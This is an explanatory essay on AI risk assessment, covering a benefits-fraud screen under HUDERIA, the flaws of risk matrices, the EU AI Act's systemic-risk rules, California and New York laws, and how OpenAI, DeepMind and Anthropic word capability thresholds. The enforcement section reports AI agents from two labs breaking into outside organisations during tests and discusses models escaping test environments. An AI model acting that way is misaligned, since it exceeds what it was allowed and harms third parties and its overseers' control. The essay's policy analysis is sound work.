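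The effect of a wrong flag depends on the caseworkers. If they stop payments to a quarter of the honest people the screen flags, 1,470 people lose income they are entitled to, 490 in the first group and 980 in the second. An honest claimant's chance of losing payments this way is 1 per cent in the first group, 2 per cent in the second and 1.5 per cent overall.

Two assessors can rate the same screen differently and both be right. One might estimate a 1.5 per cent chance that a particular honest claimant will lose their payments and write "unlikely", while a colleague considers the chance that anyone will and writes "almost certain". HUDERIA separates probability from the number of people affected, but a team can still apply "probability" to one claimant or to the whole population. The agency can avoid this confusion by choosing the unit first, for example the expected number of people who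 wrongly lose payments each time it runs the screen.

The risk also depends on the period considered. If the agency ran the screen every year and its errors were independent, an honest person in the second group would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag within five years (1 − 0.92^5), compared with 18 per cent in the first group. In practice the screen would probably flag many of the same people again, so the harm would fall repeatedly on fewer people.

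The agency also has to decide what to compare the screen with. HUDERIA includes questions about whether existing methods might do the job better and what marginal risk AI would add. If caseworkers choosing cases by hand already wrongly stop 1,000 people's payments a year, an annual screen that replaced them and wrongly stopped 1,470 would add 470 to the total. But the caseworkers might have left many of those 1,470 people alone, and the net increase of 470 doesn't show how many.

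### Where the estimates come from

The agency's best source of evidence before launch is a pilot. The agency can run the model on current claimants without acting on the scores and have investigators check the results. If the pilot includes 1,000 honest people from each group, the screen should flag about 40 in one group and 80 in the other. The 95 per cent margins of error are about 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between the groups is very likely real. With 100 honest people from each group, the screen would flag about 4 and 8, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

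Rare harms are harder to measure. Suppose none of 300 honest people in a live pilot wrongly loses payments. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of people to get an upper limit on the true rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is 1 per cent here. So even after a pilot with no harm, 980 of 98,000 honest claimants could still wrongly lose their payments.

A pilot also relies on the investigators to judge correctly who is honest. If they are quicker to see fraud in people born abroad, they will record some wrong flags as correct ones, and the measured false-positive rate for that group will be too low. Having a second team check a sample of the cases without knowing where the claimants were born would help.

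The agency can check the pilot against comparable systems elsewhere. If screens in three similar cities had false-positive rates between 3 and 12 per cent, the agency would need a good explanation for a forecast of 0.5 per cent. But the comparison is limited, because another city may have different data and may never stop a payment before a hearing.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI systems, are useful for finding kinds of harm the agency hadn't thought of. They are poor evidence of how often harm occurs, because they record failures without counting the systems that worked, and they omit harm that victims never noticed or reported.

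Claimants can supply some of the missing information. The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of affected people or their representatives "where appropriate", and the Article 29 Working Party expects a controller to document its reasons if it doesn't ask them or goes against what they say. Claimants can't tell the agency its false-positive rate, but they may well know that its letters often go to old addresses, so that people miss the deadline to respond. In that case the agency's assumption that a quarter of wrong flags end in stopped payments is too low.

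HUDERIA's advice on judging probability is weaker than its advice on severity. It sensibly allows teams to use statistics, judgement and knowledge of the context. But the Council of Europe also says that the level of probability generally depends on the kind, quantity and quality of information suggesting that the risk is likely to materialise. Taken literally, this would make a risk look improbable just because nobody had studied it. The agency should give its estimate and its uncertainty separately, for example "about 1.5 per cent, but it could be anything from 0.5 to 4".

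### Risk matrices

Teams often combine their estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose the agency's matrix has three bands for each and gives them 1, 2 or 3 points. The likelihood bands are below 10 per cent, 10 to 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent. Severity is the number of people who would wrongly lose a month's payment, with bands below 100, from 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000. The agency multiplies the points and rates 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

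It then compares two risks, a faulty data link and a delay in the post.

| Risk | Chance | People affected | Matrix score | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data link | 9% | 9,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 (medium) | 810 |
| Postal delay | 55% | 150 | 3 × 2 = 6 (high) | about 83 |

The matrix gives the postal delay higher priority than the faulty data link, although the data link has nearly ten times the expected harm. An agency that especially wants to avoid large disasters would find this ranking even worse.

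The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this kind of error in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He also showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. In the agency's matrix, for example, a harm to 1,100 people and a harm to 90,000 people both score 3 for severity. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 per cent.

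Matrices perform worst when more severe harms are less likely. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's paper, points out that this is common, because many situations combine frequent small harms with rare large ones. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity. A simple matrix splits each scale at 0.5 and rates a risk "low" if it is in the lower half of both and "medium" if it is in the upper half of one. A risk with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 is rated low and has an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk with severity 0.1 and probability 0.65 is rated medium and has an expected harm of 0.065. Every other pair of a low and a medium risk is also ranked in the wrong order, so an agency using this matrix would do worse than if it ranked the risks at random.

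Cox proposes a minimum standard called weak consistency, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The agency's matrix fails even this standard. It rates a 9 per cent chance of harming 990 people as low and a 51 per cent chance of harming 110 people as high, although the expected number of people harmed is 89 in the first case and 56 in the second. Moving the boundaries could fix this, but the ratings in between could still be in the wrong order.

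Matrices are useful for a first sorting because they are quick and make a team discuss every risk on its list. But a team that knows enough to choose a band can usually estimate ranges for the probability and the number of people affected, and multiply them. This takes a few minutes longer and avoids the errors above.

### Whether rights can be scored

The agency can count the people who lose a month's payment, but it is much less clear how it should compare that harm with investigating people more often because they were born abroad. Critics of scoring argue that the agency shouldn't put the two on a common scale at all. In their view, a rights violation is a legal wrong done to a particular person, and the system's benefits to others don't make it smaller. Once the agency has turned wrongs into points, it can trade them off against each other or against money saved.

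For example, suppose engineers improve the fraud screen's model so that its false-positive rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent for people born in the country but stays at 8 per cent for people born abroad. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 5,880 to 4,410, so any score based on the total improves. But an honest person born abroad is now eight times as likely to be flagged as an honest person born in the country, up from twice as likely. A court might well consider the new model more discriminatory.

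Mantelero objects more narrowly to purely mathematical scaling. He criticizes, among others, an earlier HUDERIA index that added a severity score of up to 6 to a likelihood score of up to 4. In such an index, a harm with 6 points for severity and 1 for likelihood gets the same total, 7, as a harm with 3 for severity and 4 for likelihood. Human rights law does not seem to offer a reason to treat those two harms as equal. The adopted HUDERIA method does not prescribe an index.

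Defenders of scoring reply that courts already weigh rights. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, and nobody proposes to weigh those. But public authorities may limit most rights if the limit is proportionate, and judges decide this partly by comparing how serious the interference is with how much it achieves. The legal theorist Robert Alexy has written this comparison as a formula. In a simple version, the interference and the gain are each scored as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and the interference is divided by the gain. The interference is disproportionate if the result is above 1. If the screen seriously interferes with claimants' rights (4) for a moderate public gain (2), the result is 2, so the interference is disproportionate.

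Lawyers still have to choose the 4 and the 2, so the formula doesn't make the judgement objective, but anyone who disagrees can see which number to challenge. An agency that writes only that "after careful consideration, the risks are acceptable" has also weighed claimants' rights against savings, but a claimant can't tell how.

The critics have a good case against a single total, which can hide who is harmed, but a much weaker one against counting. The agency can report that it expects 490 people in one group and 980 in the other to wrongly lose payments, how long they will wait for the money, and how many may lose their homes, without converting these harms into points. It can then explain in words whether it thinks the screen is proportionate. If another team thinks the true figure is 300 rather than 980, a larger pilot can show which estimate is more accurate, though it can't settle whether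 980 is too many.

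## Legal triggers for general-purpose models

The benefits agency knows whom its fraud screen will score and what caseworkers will do with the scores. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, doesn't know how customers will use it or whom it will affect. One customer may use the model to summarise letters, while another uses it to look for security holes in a bank's software, so a list of uses can't classify the model itself. Mondaq compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which could end up in a civilian or a military plane.

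The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law defines this as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, can spread through the many products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from the model's reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

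### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other and doesn't refer to harm. Assessors are supposed to use benchmarks and other technical tools, but Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score.

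The law presumes that any model above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this figure. A much lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It applies to models that can generate language, images or video and perform a wide range of tasks.

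The count also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token does not always give the full total. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. A larger model with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and an assessor who left out the synthetic data would wrongly place the model below the limit.

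The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or of learning that it will. Developers usually know early that they will cross it because they reserve computing capacity well before a training run, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out. A company that settles on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in March can't wait until the run ends in September to notify the Commission.

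With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it bears the burden of proof. A company that trained inefficiently and ended up with a model far behind the leaders would have a decent argument. A company with a leading model and good safeguards would probably have a poor one, since the duties exist to secure such safeguards. Any provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has no test results from the finished model to support its case.

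The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
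- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't weight these criteria. Suppose one model was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, works with biological sequences and has 40 business users. Another used the same compute, drafts marketing emails and has 15,000 business users. The first looks more dangerous, but only the second meets the annex's one numerical threshold, which is for business users. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to designate either model. A provider whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

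### Whether training compute predicts risk

The presumption uses compute to estimate capability and capability to estimate risk. The first step is reasonable because, among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute can also be estimated before a model exists, when better evidence, such as benchmark results, isn't available.

But training methods keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gave higher but broadly consistent estimates of the yearly gain.

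If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 ÷ g^t after t years. If g is 3, the requirement falls to a ninth in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^24. If g is 6, it falls to a thirty-sixth, or about 2.8 × 10^23. The requirement would fall below 10^23, the figure for counting as general-purpose, in about two years and seven months at the faster rate and a little over four years at the slower one.

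These averages may not hold for every model. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of the gains depend on scale and that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If so, small models will become dangerous later than the calculation implies, and the limit will still lose its original meaning, but more slowly.

It isn't even clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the limit. If the limit is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that could help an attacker in 2024 can give the same help in 2026, when developers need less compute to build one like it. If the limit is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise, because leading developers use ever more compute. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above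 10^25 by June 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) leans towards the second view. It describes a class that follows the state of the art and may also change as society adapts to more advanced models. Society does adapt to some dangers, for instance by patching software, but it is much less able to adapt to pathogens.

The official count of computation covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, so it leaves out the computation used to run the model after release. Suppose one user of a 100-billion-parameter model gets a 1,000-token answer, which takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. Another user has the model make 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and keeps the best, which takes about 2 × 10^19. The second user uses 100,000 times as much computation and may well solve a problem that the first could not. Even if this computation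 counted, it would be only 1/500,000 of the training limit.

These weaknesses support the Frontier Model Forum's view that compute is at best a first filter. The Act partly allows for them, since a model below the compute limit still belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities. But its provider would have to recognise and report those capabilities, or the Commission would have to learn of them some other way.

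### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

Once a model is in the class, its provider has to decide which risks are acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they are meeting their duties. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, although *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes the Code as creating one. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and the European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

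The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the decision in three measures.

- Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. They must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", be "measurable", and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must add a safety margin.
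- Measure 4.2 allows the provider to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must first bring them down, and it may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
- Measure 1.1 requires a written framework containing the tiers, the safeguards for each, and an estimate of when the provider expects to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions stated.

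Providers must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get round. Suppose a developer's second biological tier begins when a model can correct 60 per cent of the errors in a set of laboratory protocols. The developer thinks that better prompting and tools could later add 10 percentage points, and that its own testers may have missed another 5. It therefore applies the second tier's safeguards at 45 per cent. A competitor with the same test allows only 5 points and waits until 55 per cent. If both models score 50 per cent, only the first developer adds the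 safeguards.

Both could satisfy Measure 4.1 if they justified their margins. Martino Lena's main objection to the Code is that it requires justifications but leaves providers a lot of freedom over what counts as an adequate one. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This is a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally capable model. She proposes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that it can compare them.

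The Code sets firmer requirements for who makes the decision. Measure 8.1 requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing and owning risks, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). An outsider should then at least be able to find out who chose the 5-point margin.

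### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, assigns duties based on compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is one whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use essentially the same conditions, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

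A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is outside the frontier class under California law. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has some duties in California, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but doesn't need a framework. The revenue condition spares small firms the paperwork regardless of how dangerous their models are.

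Both states define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, as summarised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 frauds of $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

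SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it sets no numerical threshold for probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will help somebody kill more than 50 people. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material, because the chance is small but regulators of dams and chemical plants worry about chances of that size. They would also have to settle whether the model materially contributed if it supplied one step of ten and a textbook supplied the rest. "Foreseeable" is hard to apply because what a developer can foresee depends on how hard it has looked.

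These definitions have limited practical effect because SB 53 doesn't set a level of catastrophic risk above which a model can't be released. It requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, publish its framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by setting lax thresholds that are easier to meet. Thresholds vary between developers. For example, Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's has two.

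The EU Code also lets developers write their own tiers, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act itself. The Commission could therefore decide that a developer followed its framework faithfully and still did too little. California's law gives the attorney general no comparable way to challenge a lax threshold. Publishing a framework has some value because customers, journalists and other developers can criticise it, but they can't order anyone to change it.

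### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

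The AI Office soon used the mildest of its powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the AI Office directly, so his date is probably more reliable. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies according to Mondaq, though cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* applies that figure to all the requests.

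The most important case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin relied on the Euronews report and had not verified it independently. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

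The public dispute in this case is about when the rules apply, not which models they cover. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during tests, but said they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a provider must tell the Commission about a powerful model before training ends, but if a test is badly contained, the Commission can't enforce the safety duties until the model has escaped. No court has ruled on this.

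By late November the Commission did not appear to have gone beyond requests for information. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported that bans were not under discussion in Brussels and that proceedings usually take months or years. Three months is too short to show whether enforcement works. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to be able to check what providers report about themselves, including their compute. Without such checks, even the 10^25 limit depends on providers' own compute figures.

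## How developers word their capability thresholds

Because the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both leave developers to write their own capability thresholds, the exact words matter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but no replacement appears to have come out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) version 3.4 in July.

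OpenAI has two capability levels. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A "Critical" capability opens a new route with no precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm. In April it added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

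| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical level: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Critical level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked level: the same actors, with significant but not severe harm |
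| Automated AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Acceleration level: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation level: can do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI and DeepMind use different criteria to describe the people a model might help with a weapon. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while DeepMind classifies people by resources. A trained virologist with very little money is low-resourced but not a novice. A rich cult whose members have only taken a few biology courses consists of novices but may have too much money to count as low-resourced.

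For AI research, "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model would meet the first reading much sooner. DeepMind's acceleration level also can't give advance warning, because a model reaches it only after it has sped up progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical has a similar problem. It requires a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give earlier warning but is much harder to measure.

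Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at significant help with weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, and another at the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues point out. They also found that the rate of AI progress could serve as a common measure for all three companies' current wording on AI research.

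### OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, term by term

Assessors have to interpret nearly every phrase in OpenAI's definition of its High level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and one that automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

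- **"Existing bottlenecks."** Attackers may be short of skilled hackers and also of people to launder the money. A model that replaces the hackers removes one bottleneck and leaves the other. OpenAI also gives no date for "existing".
- **"Including by."** OpenAI uses these words to introduce its two examples, so a model could reach the level in some other way. It is less clear whether a model that does one of the two things automatically qualifies, or whether the assessor must also show that attacks would increase.
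- **"End-to-end."** A person might still choose the target, or restart the model when it gets stuck. One part of the Critical level rules out human intervention, but the High level doesn't mention it.
- **"Reasonably hardened."** This could mean a network with up-to-date software, or one with a security team watching it day and night.
- **"Operationally relevant."** A flaw in a program that runs on a million servers presumably qualifies. A flaw that works only if the victim has turned off a standard protection might not.

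OpenAI doesn't specify who the attacker is. It mentions tools only at the Critical level, where it describes the model as "tool-augmented". But its rules call for testing models with the best available supporting software, so tools should count at the High level too.

Suppose a laboratory lets its model attack ten practice networks. Four have known, unpatched flaws, four are fully patched, and two are patched and also have a security team. The model takes over all four unpatched networks, two of those that are only patched, and neither of those with a security team. An assessor who thinks patching is enough to make a network reasonably hardened would count six such networks and report a success rate of one in three. A colleague who thinks a security team is also necessary would count two and report no successes.

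Even if both accepted the figure of one in three, they would not know whether it was high enough, because OpenAI gives no minimum success rate. A low rate may be enough when a failed attempt does little to set the attacker back. An attacker whose tool works 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9^20). But if the first failure alerts the defenders, later attempts are much less likely to succeed.

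*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks. It points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The level of the cyber threshold therefore also affects when those safeguards apply.

OpenAI paraphrases its own terms loosely. When OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, its *Path to Astra* described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The framework refers to "critical" systems, exploits "of all severity levels" and no human intervention. A model could fit the newer description without fitting the framework's, for example if it broke into well-protected online shops but needed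 a person to step in twice. Here the looser reading led to more caution, but a developer could also use one to avoid a threshold.

### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on harm

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based because they depend on what the model can do, and DeepMind's threshold as outcome-based because it depends on added harm. They conclude that a model can meet OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold, even though both describe roughly the same kind of danger.

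They calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on company networks, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

A new model then automates the whole attack. Attempts rise to 2,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, so the expected harm rises by $200 million to $300 million. There is a strong case for rating the model High if the networks are reasonably hardened, but it has not reached DeepMind's level if "severe scale" starts at $1 billion.

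Conversely, a model might add billions of dollars to cybercrime damage without automating an attack or finding a security flaw. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that writes slightly more convincing fraudulent emails might increase that by 1 per cent, or $5 billion. Whether it reached DeepMind's level would depend on whether millions of small frauds count as "high impact cyber attacks".

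In practice, the two companies differ a little less than this contrast suggests. DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and it checks for them mainly by testing ability. OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of who could cause which harm and how. Both companies have to infer harm from ability, but OpenAI does most of that inference when it writes the threshold, while DeepMind's assessors have to do it again for each model.

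OpenAI's wording is therefore closer to what Kaplow calls a rule, and two assessors should find it easier to apply consistently, but it may go out of date. If companies improve their defences, a model that automates last year's attacks could still be rated High while causing very little extra harm. DeepMind's wording would account for this if its assessors could estimate the extra harm, which is much harder than testing a model on practice networks.

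### Choosing a baseline

Any claim about "added" harm or "meaningful" help needs a baseline. DeepMind compares its misuse levels with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and its baseline for AI research is its own researchers' performance in 2024. It gives no baseline year for its High threshold in cybersecurity. A developer could also use the models already on the market as its baseline, or set an absolute limit instead.

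Suppose 2 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI. With four successive models, the figure rises to 5, 8, 11 and 14 per cent. A developer sets its threshold at 10 extra percentage points.

If a developer compares each model with no AI, the fourth model crosses the threshold because it adds 12 points. If the developer compares each model with the one before, no model crosses the threshold because each adds only 3 points. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Under an absolute limit of 10 per cent, the third model would already cross the threshold.

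An absolute limit doesn't creep, but a model can exceed it because of what people can already do without AI. If better textbooks raised the success rate without AI to 12 per cent, every model would be over the 10 per cent limit, even one that didn't help at all. A baseline fixed in the past avoids both problems, but it becomes harder to use each year because testers have to work out how well novices would do with tools that hardly anyone still uses.

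The main argument for comparing a model with its current rivals is that a developer should consider what its own decision changes. If a free model without safeguards already gives novices the same help, withholding a new model protects very few people and deprives many others of its benefits. This argument is reasonable for a single release, provided the other model is as capable and as easy to get.

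But every developer can make the same argument, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model and conclude that their own adds almost no risk. A second model may also add risk even if it is no more capable than the first, because it reaches more people and remains available if the first developer withdraws its model or fixes its safeguards.

### Clauses about competitors

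A developer can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and still consider what its competitors do when choosing which safeguards to add. OpenAI and DeepMind both allow this.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the usual safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce when the group does this.

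DeepMind's version is looser. When it judges the remaining risk of a release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds very little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security against model theft if other developers protect similar models less. DeepMind does not promise to stay ahead of the weakest competitor or to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

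OpenAI's conditions protect better against a race to the bottom than DeepMind's clause does. If two companies both followed DeepMind's clause, each could weaken its safeguards a little in response to the other without breaking its policy. If both followed OpenAI's and had to stay more protective than the other, they couldn't both keep weakening their safeguards. But OpenAI's condition is weak when the competitor has no safeguards at all, since almost any safeguards would be more protective than none.

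DeepMind reasonably replies that its safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. This is a good reason for common rules, but it does not show that a company should do less until those rules exist.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. The company's first policy had defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

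Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The February text contains industry-wide safety recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also provides for regular risk reports, with rules on publication and outside review.

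Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive had explained the change more bluntly to TIME, saying unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

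Critics objected that a promise of this kind is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think all laboratories' safety promises are worthless. GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative.

Anthropic is right that if it had stopped alone, less careful companies might have taken the lead, and the public might have been no safer. But it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so critics can fairly object that it should have included this condition from the start. The change also makes the company harder to check. Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle compare a model's capabilities with its safeguards and conclude that Anthropic should have paused. Now the outsider also has to judge whether Anthropic's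 lead is "significant". The risk reports may make up for some of this, depending on how much Anthropic discloses in them and how free the reviewers are to disagree.

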